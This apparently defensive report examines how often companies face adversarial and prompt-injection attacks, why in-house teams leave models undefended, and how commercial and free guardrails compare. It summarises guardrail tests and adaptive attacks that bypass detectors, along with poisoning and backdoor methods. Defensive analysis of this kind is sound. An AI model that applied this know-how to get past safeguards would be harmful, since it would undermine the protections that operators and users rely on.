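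The accounts of the two scans show that people outside research laboratories are now trying prompt injection, so a company whose agent reads web pages should expect the agent to encounter some attempts. But the accounts describe no thefts, and a page with a malicious instruction may never have caused an agent to follow it. The 32% rise also means little without the starting number.

### How incident databases select their cases

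Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, six of which appear below:

| Collection | Entries, July 2026 | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Research papers and media |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Submissions from registered users |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Research papers and media |
| AVID | Over 1,500 | Research papers and media |
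| Collection by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Includes anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Research papers and media |

The large totals cover more than attacks on models. The OECD's monitor also includes unethical uses of AI and cases where people used AI to attack others. Collections based on news reports miss incidents that companies keep quiet. Bieringer and colleagues expect this to change as laws such as the EU's AI Act require companies to report serious incidents.

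MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. Its case studies include the VirusTotal and Chinese tax cases, but also many exercises by researchers. Trend Micro, a security company, submitted one based on its own research into poisoning AI models stored in the cloud. It had found 1,453 models that could have been exposed, but that figure doesn't count actual attacks.

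*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. In some, academics had attacked real products without malice. In others, the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker was likely to want. A team can use ATLAS to learn which attacks are possible, but not to calculate how often deployed models are attacked, because it includes demonstrations and doesn't count the systems that nobody attacked.

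### Why vendors' figures are so much higher

HiddenLayer (2024), which sells AI security products, reported that 77% of the companies it surveyed had identified breaches to their AI in the past year. This is more than 20 times the rate of attacks on models that Grosse and colleagues found in 2022.

In HiddenLayer's next report, 45% of respondents had traced breaches to malware in models from public repositories, 33% to chatbots and 21% to third-party applications, which suggests how broad the category of "AI breaches" is. Defences against adversarial examples would not stop malware in a downloaded file. The 77% figure may be accurate for "AI breaches" as respondents understood the term, but it does not measure how often attackers evade, poison or copy models.

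Many companies may not know whether they have had a breach. NHI Mgmt Group's *Agentic AI breach risk is rising fast, but are controls keeping up?* reports that 31% of respondents to the survey for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) didn't know whether they had had an AI security breach in the past year. HiddenLayer's announcement of the report describes a survey of 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page offering the report refers to more than 500 security professionals. The difference may have an innocent explanation, but a buyer should ask about it before relying on the percentages.

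Other surveys also use broad categories. FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins, reported that 65% of respondents had a confirmed "AI identity-related" incident, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* cites a finding by the research firm Gartner that 41% of organisations had had some kind of AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by insiders and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. If each affected organisation had one incident, about 11% of all organisations suffered a malicious attack on AI infrastructure, and that figure would include ordinary break-ins.

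Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the US and UK said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning. ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform, commissioned the survey. In 2022, two of the 139 practitioners (1.4%) had described poisoning. Attacks may have become more common in those three years, and managers may hear about incidents that individual engineers don't. But poisoning is so hard to detect that a quarter of organisations are unlikely to have confirmed a case, so some managers probably counted ordinary data errors as poisoning.

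## Why do in-house teams struggle with these defences?

Most in-house practitioners interviewed by researchers had never tried to defend a model against adversarial attacks. Some had not heard of the attacks. Others knew about them but couldn't tell whether their models were at risk, or assumed that a colleague or supplier was dealing with the problem. The lack of defences did little harm where outsiders couldn't reach the model. Where they can, training and clearer responsibilities can improve a company's defences a good deal, but even a well-organised team will have no defence against some attacks, because none has been invented yet.

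### Whom the researchers asked

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, most of them large and in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. They questioned both the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each one. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, three said they secured their machine learning systems and 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's summary gives the second figure as 25 of 28, apparently counting three government organisations that gave no clear answer.) The sample left out start-ups and favoured organisations with a strong interest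 in security, so the average company was probably less prepared.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They asked each person to draw a machine learning project and explain how someone might attack it. They also approached two large multinationals, which refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

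Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, investigated why companies don't deploy defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists, engineers and analysts who had spent at least a year building models, or gathering data for them, at a company. They recruited on Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in it.

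Nearly half of the 21 people interviewed did not know about adversarial machine learning. Twenty had never implemented a defence, only one had tested a model for these weaknesses before release, and none monitored their models for attacks. Even if the sample had been random, 20 out of 21 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 76% and almost 100%. It wasn't random, and people who take work on Upwork may differ from permanent staff, so the interviews are better evidence of how teams come to leave models undefended than of how many do.

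For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals with backgrounds in security, privacy or machine learning. The researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the paper.

### Why knowledge doesn't reach the team

Researchers publish new machine learning methods faster than anyone can learn them, so Mink and colleagues' interviewees mostly learned what a project, course or compliance rule required. That almost never included attacks on models. Clients and managers set many of the project goals, and the interviewees thought these people were unlikely to know about the attacks either. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. None of the interviewees had come across attacks on models in an online course. Three had taken university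 courses that covered them, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a specific defence.

Most of the available knowledge was in research papers. One interviewee guessed that one practitioner in ten could follow an academic paper, and a second interviewee had to read each paper three or four times. Blogs and podcasts reached more people, but tended to explain the attacks and leave out the defences.

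Practitioners often ask a colleague for help with a difficult paper, but only one interviewee, who worked on military intelligence, had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. This interviewee was also the only one whose assigned work had included adversarial attacks. Even in military intelligence, clients often didn't ask for protection, so the team had to insist on it.

Some people had heard of the attacks but confused them with ordinary break-ins. When Bieringer and colleagues asked about evasion, one participant replied that the attacker would have to know "which keys we use", although evasion requires no password or key. Another thought a backdoor in a model meant a malicious Python module. Such misunderstandings can lead teams to believe that a secure login will stop attacks that need only ordinary queries.

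One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees, an engineer at a data science contractor, made this mistake about models that outsiders could reach through an exposed API. The engineer was concerned about adversarial examples, but believed that an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's backend and change its data. In fact, an attacker could send altered inputs through the API like any customer. A general warning about adversarial examples would not have helped, because the engineer already knew about them but did not know what access they require.

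A manager who built models for a bank also trusted the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. But clients could send inputs to the models and read the outputs. A dishonest client with a valid account would pass the security team's checks and could then use ordinary queries to learn about the customers in the training data.

### Why teams can't see the risk

The interviewees constantly tested their models' accuracy on ordinary data, but that is a poor guide to how a model performs in the worst case. One data scientist challenged colleagues to try any input they liked and offered a treat to whoever broke the model. This is close to red teaming, but most such tests covered accidental problems, such as negative numbers, odd formats or very complex sentences, so they were unlikely to find an input designed to fool the model.

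Monitoring had the same gap. The engineer with the exposed API sometimes compared current data with data from a month earlier, and others waited for clients to report errors. Either method might reveal poisoning that badly damaged a model, but a few successful evasions would be lost among the usual mistakes. If the insurer's fraud classifier handles 50,000 claims a month and gets 5% of them wrong, a fraudster who gets 20 claims past it raises the number of errors from 2,500 to 2,520, while the monthly total typically varies by about 50 through chance alone.

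A team that doesn't look for attacks finds none, so it has no evidence to justify a request for time or money to look. In Bieringer and colleagues' study, a participant whose company let users upload images said that poisoning was "not really a concern" because the company had not observed much of it. That is a good reason only if the company had a reliable way to detect poisoning.

### Separate teams, and nobody in charge

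An attack on a model can begin in one team's work and cause harm in another's. Poisoned data, for example, may do no damage until the model is in use. Mink and colleagues found that the people responsible for data, training and deployment often knew little about each other's work. Data scientists didn't know how their company had gathered or checked the data, and a data engineer didn't know what the models were for. One data scientist simply received data from the client and trained on it.

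The insurer could miss a backdoor attack even if each team did its own job properly. The data team might know that a new contractor had labelled some claims, but not that a few hundred bad labels can plant a backdoor. The modelling team might know about backdoors but assume someone had checked the labels. The security team might watch the servers and never look at the labels.

The security team could bring the others together, but the manager at the bank said the two groups had never worked on a project together and lived in "two different sets of worlds".

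Models tend to go undefended when nobody is assigned to protect them. When Mink and colleagues asked who should protect the models, one engineer left it to the security programmer and an analyst left it to the security or IT staff. A data scientist thought any resulting bug would be the web developers' responsibility, and a software engineer said the owner of the company would be responsible for a breach. A few interviewees took some responsibility themselves. One removed private information from a dataset without being told to, but this would probably stop if that person left.

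Companies also expect suppliers to defend their models for them. Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts thought popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against adversarial attacks. These libraries supply the tools for building a model, but its weaknesses depend largely on how the company trains it. Ten of the 28 organisations rented machine learning as a service. One respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms, but no provider knows all of a customer's risks.

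### Time, accuracy and the price of specialists

A defence takes time to develop and may make the model less accurate from the first day, while its benefits appear only if someone attacks. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees said projects had such short deadlines that nobody had the time or energy to develop defences. Another said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because the bank would lose money. If a bank's model makes 100,000 decisions a year and each mistake costs $100, losing one percentage point of accuracy costs $100,000 a year.

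About two-thirds of Kakkad and colleagues' respondents expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance. Adversarial training does usually make image classifiers several points less accurate, but limiting queries or checking where data came from doesn't change the model's answers. A team that thinks of security only as a change to the model may therefore reject measures that don't reduce accuracy along with those that do.

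Bieringer and colleagues asked 14 people what their company's checklist for AI projects included. Thirteen listed performance and six listed security. When a deadline approaches, a team is likely to drop work that isn't on the list.

Most interviewees in Mink and colleagues' study would have looked for a ready-made solution. One planned to search for a Python package and another to see what Google Cloud offered. None knew of any existing tool, although several free toolkits were available. The alternative was to build a defence from a research paper, and one engineer said reproducing published results was never straightforward. Specialists have the same trouble, as the researchers who built AutoAdvExBench found.

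Hiring specialists to defend models is expensive. The interviewee in military intelligence thought an adequate defence would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and cost millions of dollars a year. This is one person's estimate, from a field with unusually capable attackers, and an ordinary company might need less. But even one specialist is a large expense for a firm with a handful of data scientists, and that person might not know enough to cover privacy, poisoning and language models.

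### Do these findings still hold?

The four studies mostly describe classifiers and forecasting models. Since then, many more people have started to build applications on language models, and a team that uses a commercial model gets some protection from its provider. The share of teams with no defence has therefore probably fallen, but newer interviews suggest that the underlying problems remain.

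Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 independent developers in China who build AI agents. Only one brought up prompt injection unasked, and 11 did not recognise risks such as evasion when the interviewer named them. The developers worried more about false or harmful answers. Nine put security off, for example until their product had grown or faced a real threat, and ten shifted some of the responsibility to platforms, service providers or users.

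Zhang and colleagues excluded people who built agents for companies, so their results don't measure in-house teams. But the independent developers they studied had no other departments to communicate with, and many still lacked knowledge, put the work off and relied on a supplier. Better communication between teams would therefore probably not solve these problems on its own.

Awareness would not solve the problem either. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe about privacy. The developers knew of ways to reduce the risks but said hardly anyone used them. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who test generative AI by attacking it. These testers had both the skills and the assignment, which most interviewees in the older studies lacked, but the study found that resistance and inertia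 within their organisations still made their work less effective.

These three studies support the older explanations. None of them repeats Mink and colleagues' questions with company teams that build language-model applications, so they don't provide an updated figure to replace 20 out of 21.

### Is it reasonable to do nothing?

Teams may also neglect these defences because they have better uses for the money. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the organisation's main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Seven of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to carry out such attacks. Companies have reported few sophisticated attacks on models, which gives this view some support.

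Some teams could sensibly spend their security budget elsewhere, because outsiders have little opportunity to attack their models. The best evidence for this is a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. Almost half (48.1%) said that outsiders could not query their model, and a quarter said that outsiders had no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Similarly, several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees forecast sales or public finances, often from internal records.

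Grosse and colleagues also state the economic rule. A defence is worth having only if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent:

cost of defence < chance of a successful attack × loss × share of the loss prevented

Suppose a successful attack would cost the insurer $500,000, and a defence would prevent half of that loss. A team of specialists at $2 million a year would not pay for itself even if an attack were certain every year, because it would save only $250,000. But if $10,000 of an engineer's work on query limits, logging and basic tests gave the same benefit, it would pay for itself once the yearly chance of an attack exceeded 4%. So a company with good reason to refuse an expensive defence may still be wrong to do nothing.

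Neglect is a reasonable choice only if someone has also considered the risk. The engineer with the exposed API considered it and got it wrong, and most of the other interviewees had never assessed their models. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access their systems gave to outsiders. This suggests that companies set access to suit the business, and that many safe models are safe by accident. The risk changes if a company later puts an internal model behind a public API, but a team that never made a decision about security has nothing to prompt it to reconsider.

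A lack of known incidents is weak evidence that a particular company is safe. One security professional interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud, probably without knowing that their methods had a name. In August 2026, the security nonprofit OWASP again put prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications, although relatively few incidents had been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The list reflects the judgement of practitioners, who may overestimate the danger but don't take the low count as proof of safety.

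On balance, low risk explains why neglecting these defences has often done little harm, but it is a much weaker explanation for why so few teams had checked whether their risk was low. A team might need only an afternoon to find out who can query its model and what they could gain by fooling it.

### What a company can fix

The cheapest change is to make one person responsible for each model's security and give that person time for it. Mink and colleagues suggest an informal advocate within the machine learning team or, if the company can afford it, a dedicated specialist. If it can't, someone on the security team could learn enough machine learning to help with simpler measures, such as removing sensitive records from training data. Mink and colleagues also recommend setting aside time for security checks during development, so that developers don't have to fit them around their other tasks.

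Software companies have improved their security in this way before. In 2001, the Code Red worm spread through an error in one line of Microsoft's web server software. Early the next year, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and paired its developers with security experts. This grew into a standard process for writing safer software. Kumar and colleagues report that known vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Other changes may have contributed, and the figures come from Microsoft's own employees, but falls of that size suggest that reorganisation can improve security substantially.

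Training should help too, although the evidence is limited. Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But they ran six such tests on 12 people, and only the result for a background in privacy remained significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

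They also gave 15 students two hacking exercises. In one, the students had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it misinterpreted orders for a popular cookie. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students were already keen on security or hacking contests, and the questionnaire measured their opinions, so it is unclear whether such exercises would teach an ordinary data scientist to protect a model.

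A short talk may not be enough to teach staff about these attacks. Mink and colleagues defined adversarial machine learning for their interviewees and gave examples, but some immediately formed wrong ideas about what an attacker needs or which defences work, and it took a detailed discussion to correct them. A course that uses the company's own models, and lists the access each attack on them requires, would probably work better than a general introduction.

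### What a company can't fix

Microsoft's reforms were effective against errors that programmers knew how to correct, such as the faulty line of code that the Code Red worm exploited. Adversarial examples can't be traced to a faulty line of code, so training staff and reorganising teams will help a company find these weaknesses sooner but won't give it a way to remove them all.

The same limit applies to measuring risk. One machine learning engineer told Kumar and colleagues that no system could be immune to spoofing, but wanted to know how well a system could be expected to perform under attack and what the worst possible outcome was. Nobody can fully predict that performance, least of all for a chatbot that accepts any text. A specialist or an AI agent could run better tests than an untrained team, but a failed attack would still not prove that the system was secure.

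Mink and colleagues didn't recommend particular defences, partly because current ones may not work against future attacks. They advised companies to start with simple monitoring, which needn't make the model less accurate, and to prepare to respond if the monitoring reveals a problem.

The company can do much more about the worst possible outcome, because that depends on what it lets the system do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* by Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, in which an automated attacker tried to make language models reveal secrets from their instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When separate software checked each response against fixed rules before the user received it, no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks. Most of the researchers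 work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences, so an independent test would be welcome.

A programmer could write a filter like this without training in adversarial machine learning. It suits this task because the developer knows exactly which secret to look for. But the insurer can't write a similar rule for its fraud classifier, because it doesn't know in advance which low-scoring claims are fraudulent.

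## What do commercial products offer, and how well do they work?

Companies sell more than 200 security products for AI, but most protect language-model applications, and very few make a custom classifier harder to fool. Commercial guardrails stop many common attacks. Buyers can't easily tell which is best, because vendors run many of the published comparisons and usually come first in their own. In more independent tests, free guardrails often match or beat paid ones.

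### What companies sell

OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a directory from the security nonprofit, lists 238 commercial products and 40 open-source ones. Most products do one or more of five jobs:

| Product | What it does | Attacks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner for models and data | Checks files for malware and tampering, and sometimes for signs of a backdoor | Poisoning and malicious model files |
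| Runtime guardrail | Filters inputs and outputs while the application runs | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and some data leaks |
| Automated red teaming | Sends many attacks to a system, usually before release | Finds jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks, but doesn't block them |
| Expert testing | People attack the system and report what worked | Any attack the customer asks about |
| Monitoring | Records queries and looks for suspicious patterns | Model extraction and repeated attempts at evasion or injection |

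Many vendors combine several of these. HiddenLayer, for example, checks models and the software packages they depend on for tampering, runs red-team exercises, and monitors live systems for prompt injection and model theft, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026).

Companies also sell tools that list a customer's AI systems, which they call "posture management" tools. Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, describes one from Noma Security that finds where a company is building AI applications and which data and systems those applications can access. Such a list could help a company that doesn't know which of its models outsiders can reach, but it doesn't stop an attack.

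### Why few products harden a custom classifier

OWASP's directory has sections for generative AI, agents and red teaming. Alspach's list covers posture management, agent security, governance, runtime protection and red teaming. Neither has a category for making a customer's own classifier more robust.

Some vendors cover classifiers in other ways. HiddenLayer (2026) says it secures "predictive" AI as well as generative AI and agents, and the insurer's fraud classifier is a predictive model. The insurer could buy a scan of the model file, an alert when someone seems to be copying the classifier, or a test by experts. But none of these would change the score the classifier gives a cleverly altered claim.

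One reason for this gap is that a guardrail company can sell much the same filter to thousands of customers, because their applications all receive ordinary text. The insurer's classifier receives repair costs, dates and vehicle types, and a fraudster can change some of these more easily than others. A consultant could set up adversarial training around those changes, but most of the work would be specific to the insurer.

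### Free tools and the skill they demand

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is the free tool that best fits a custom classifier. It is a Python library of attacks and defences, including adversarial training, and covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference. It saves a lot of programming, but it still needs a specialist and demands more skill than the other free tools. The user has to connect the model, choose suitable attacks, and recognise when an attack has failed only because of gradient masking. Many of the attacks were designed for images, so without extra rules they might produce impossible inputs, such as an insurance claim with a negative repair cost.

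Most other free testing tools are for language models. Cankurt's *36 Best AI Security Tools (2026)* lists 16 open-source tools and puts garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo in the testing category.

- **garak**, from Nvidia, sends a large library of attack prompts to a language model and checks the answers automatically. A developer who is comfortable with a command line can run it. Someone still has to decide which of the reported failures matter, and a clean result mainly shows that the model resists known attacks.
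- **PyRIT**, from Microsoft, is a kit for building attacks, including long conversations in which one model attacks another. It needs a programmer to connect the target and define what counts as success, and preferably someone with experience of red teaming to design the attacks.
- **Promptfoo** generates attacks on an application from a description of what the application is for, and can repeat the tests whenever a developer changes the application. It probably suits an ordinary software team best, but the team has to spell out its own rules, such as who may receive a refund.

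Companies can also download guardrail models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A company that uses one needs an engineer to host it, choose its settings and test it on real traffic. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured the cost of running an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on a rented chip. Checking a million short requests cost about $129 one at a time, or about $4 in large batches. These figures cover only the time the chip was busy. At the rental price they imply, about $2.40 an hour, a company that keeps one chip running all month would pay about $1,750 even if few requests arrived.

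### Who owns the products

Larger security firms have bought several of the best-known specialists. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. In August 2026, Anaconda, which distributes software for Python programmers, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features to its platform (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

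OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, whose tools more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and has promised to keep the current tools open source. Anyone can keep using the code Promptfoo has already released, but OpenAI could reserve new features for Frontier. Some customers may also want a second tool for testing OpenAI's own models, since OpenAI can now influence how Promptfoo tests them.

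HiddenLayer has stayed independent and raised $100 million in September 2026, with Microsoft's venture fund among the investors. SiliconANGLE reports that the company gained more than 50 customers for its platform in a year. The money makes HiddenLayer less likely to go out of business during a customer's contract, but neither figure measures how well its products work.

### Comparisons run by vendors

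Most published comparisons cover guardrails, so buyers have much less evidence about scanners, monitoring and red-teaming products. Three recent comparisons come from companies that tested their own guardrail:

- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, tested DKnownAI Guard, their company's product, against three rivals.
- NeuralTrust compared its own jailbreak detector with those of Amazon and Microsoft in July 2026.
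- Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, compared their own detector with figures that other people had published about its rivals.

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, tests the guardrails built into three cloud platforms. It does not name the platforms or rank a Palo Alto Networks product.

| Test | What it used | Detection rate / false positive rate | Who came first |
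|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,018 inputs from eight public datasets | DKnownAI 96.5% / 9.6%; Lakera 95.3% / 12.7%; Amazon 87.2% / 10.2%; Microsoft 83.9% / 14.5% | The tester's product |
| NeuralTrust | 21,600 prompts of its own, in nine languages | NeuralTrust 92.0% / 2.3%; Amazon 74.1% / 0.0%; Microsoft 33.0% / 0.0% | The tester's product |
| Goehausen and Sousa | 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets | Gate 95.4% / 1.0%; rivals' figures vary by dataset | The tester's product, on 8 of 15 ranked datasets |
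| Unit 42 | 123 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts | Platform 1: 53% / 0.1%; Platform 2: 91% / 0.6%; Platform 3: 92% / 13.1% | Depends on the false positives a buyer can accept |

Every vendor that included its own product came first overall. Waibl and colleagues point out the same pattern in another ranking, the AI Guardrails Index, whose publisher's products lead most categories. A company naturally trains its product on the kinds of attack it considers important and then tests for the same kinds, so these results don't prove that anyone cheated.

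Some of the winning margins are also very small. DKnownAI had the lowest false positive rate because it correctly allowed 150 of the 166 harmless inputs, while Amazon's guardrail allowed 149. DKnownAI detected ten more of the 852 attacks than Lakera did. Li and colleagues reviewed every input themselves to decide which were harmful, so a few different judgements could have changed the order. The harmless inputs came from datasets of attacks, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary traffic and probably inflates every product's false positive rate.

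NeuralTrust says its product's detection rate is 18 percentage points higher than Amazon's "at matched false-positive rates", but its own table lists false-positive rates of 2.3% for NeuralTrust and 0.0% for Amazon. If an application received a million requests, including 1,000 attacks, NeuralTrust's product would catch 920 attacks and wrongly flag about 23,000 harmless requests, so only about 4% of its flags would be real attacks. Amazon's would catch 741 and wrongly flag fewer than 500. Many companies would prefer Amazon's result. NeuralTrust admits that it had an advantage because it built the test around its own categories.

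A product's average score can hide a weakness in the setting a buyer cares about. NeuralTrust's false positive rate was 0.6% on prompts for airlines but 5.7% on prompts for energy companies. Its prompt injection detector caught 99.8% of attacks overall, in a test that used the same kinds of data as its training, but only 81.1% of those aimed at agents that browse the web.

Gate AI's test is more careful in some ways. Goehausen and Sousa used one threshold for every dataset, and reported the datasets on which Gate came fifth or seventh. But for the main results, they trained Gate on four-fifths of the samples and tested it on the rest, so its training data included prompts from the same datasets. They did not run the rival products themselves, and some of the rivals' figures may describe versions no longer for sale.

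Unit 42 also had an interest in the outcome, since its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that could supplement a cloud platform's guardrails. Its results still show clearly how much settings matter. With every filter at its strictest level, Platform 3 blocked 95 harmless maths questions. Platform 2 caught almost as many jailbreaks as Platform 3 and made far fewer mistakes. Buyers can't use these results to choose between the platforms because Unit 42 did not name them, and the results date from before March 2025.

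Some vendors publish even less. Enkrypt AI advertises *When Guardrails Bend*, its test of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Meta's guardrails with 2,160 attacks, and says it found "significant gaps", but the public page gives no results.

### More independent tests

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, independent researchers Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) reported that GPT-4 got a higher overall score than five specialised systems, including products such as Lakera Guard, when it was simply asked whether each request was harmful. One of the five, LLM Guard, detected none of the plainly worded harmful requests in nine of eleven categories. However, some of these systems were built to recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections, so they were partly being tested on a task they weren't designed for.

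*BELLS-O*, the successor to that study, corrects for this by testing most specialised systems only on their main task. Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems, and none of the researchers works for a guardrail vendor. Lakera Guard is the commercial product in this selection of the results:

| Task | System | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3Guard (free) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
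| Plain harmful requests | Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard (free) | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b, the best general model | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2, a general model | 90.5% | 15.9% |

The free guardrails look better than Lakera's product on the first two tasks, unless a buyer cares only about detection. The 81.9% is less damning than it looks because those harmless requests were wrapped in the language of a jailbreak, and many companies would be happy to block them. But Lakera Guard also flagged a fifth of 300 plainly harmless requests. At that rate, an application would turn away about 200,000 of every million harmless requests.

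The researchers used Lakera's default settings, which Lakera expects customers to adjust. Goehausen and Sousa note that Lakera advertises a false positive rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, measured on its own benchmark after calibration for each customer. The gap between 0.1% and 20.3% is so large that a buyer should ignore both figures and measure the rate on its own traffic.

Free guardrails have similar problems with unfamiliar inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new attacks. Its training data may have included some of the public prompts. Two other guardrail models sometimes wrote harmful content instead of blocking it.

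Even a neutral tester can favour one product by accident. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from Mistral scored a suspiciously high 97%. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of the test prompts. When they paraphrased those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while other systems' scores hardly changed.

Performance also depends on what a customer wants to block. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on cases built from more than 150 real policies in eight fields. In finance, where the cases included fraud and money laundering, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety detected 0.0% of violations, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 53.0%, and a free Granite Guardian model 86.0%. Microsoft's filter mainly looks for content such as hate and violence, so it may do that job well and still be nearly useless for enforcing an insurer's rules. Two of the researchers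 work for Virtue AI, an AI security company, but the test included none of its products.

A detector that rarely flags harmless prompts when tested on them individually can still stop an agent from finishing harmless tasks. PIGuard wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*, but it nearly halved the number of harmless tasks that an agent completed in Nasr and colleagues' tests. An agent may read many documents and tool outputs during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the task.

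### Tests against adaptive attackers

None of the three vendors that ranked their own products reports testing against attackers who adapt to the product. Li and colleagues used fixed datasets. NeuralTrust altered its prompts in ten standard ways, such as adding typing errors. This is useful, but an adaptive attacker would learn from each refusal. Goehausen and Sousa leave adaptive attacks for future work, and *BELLS-O* doesn't cover them either.

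The few tests that come closer are discouraging. Kang and colleagues used automated searches to improve their attacks and found that the guardrails remained vulnerable. Mindgard's *Bypassing LLM guardrails* describes attacks that evaded six detectors, including Microsoft's commercial one. Mindgard sells red teaming, however, so it benefits from such findings. The strongest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive search succeeded in 90% of scenarios against both Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor.

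Researchers have tested only a few commercial products in this way, so we can't conclude that they all fail equally. Anthropic's classifiers have held up better, but Anthropic uses them to protect its own models and doesn't sell them separately, so the insurer couldn't put them in front of a different model. Until a vendor shows a similar result for a product on sale, buyers should assume that a determined attacker will eventually get past any product they choose.

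### What vendors add

Most attackers are not that determined, and many reuse attacks that someone else has published. In Unit 42's test, Platform 2 blocked 112 of 123 jailbreaks that had previously worked on a language model, and wrongly blocked six of 1,000 harmless prompts. A company that switched on such a filter would be stopping most casual attempts within a day, and would rarely block its other users by mistake. It might get the same protection from a free model, but only if it had someone to install and maintain it.

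Vendors can also learn from many customers at once. The insurer might see a new kind of prompt injection once a year, and only after it has worked. A vendor that sees it at one company can update the filter for all the others. NeuralTrust says it looks for its classifiers' mistakes in customers' traffic, groups them by type, writes similar training examples, and releases the retrained model only if it beats the old one. It says this cut one classifier's false positive rate on short transactional messages from about 5% to zero. No outsider has confirmed the figure, but the method is sensible, and a company with a single application couldn't copy it.

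Sharing a filter also helps attackers, who can often sign up for the same product, practise on it in private, and then target every company that relies on it with whatever worked. Pooled experience helps much less with the insurer's fraud classifier, since attacks on other customers would rarely involve the same inputs.

The best reason to pay is probably to save engineering time. A small team would need months to build a test set like NeuralTrust's, which covers nine languages and five industries. A vendor also hosts the filter, keeps it running and follows new research, which in-house teams struggle to find time for. Expert testers, unlike free software, can study one particular system and change their approach when an attack fails. Hiring good testers is therefore a realistic way to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The customer still has to decide which weaknesses matter and fix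 them.

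## When is a commercial product worth buying?

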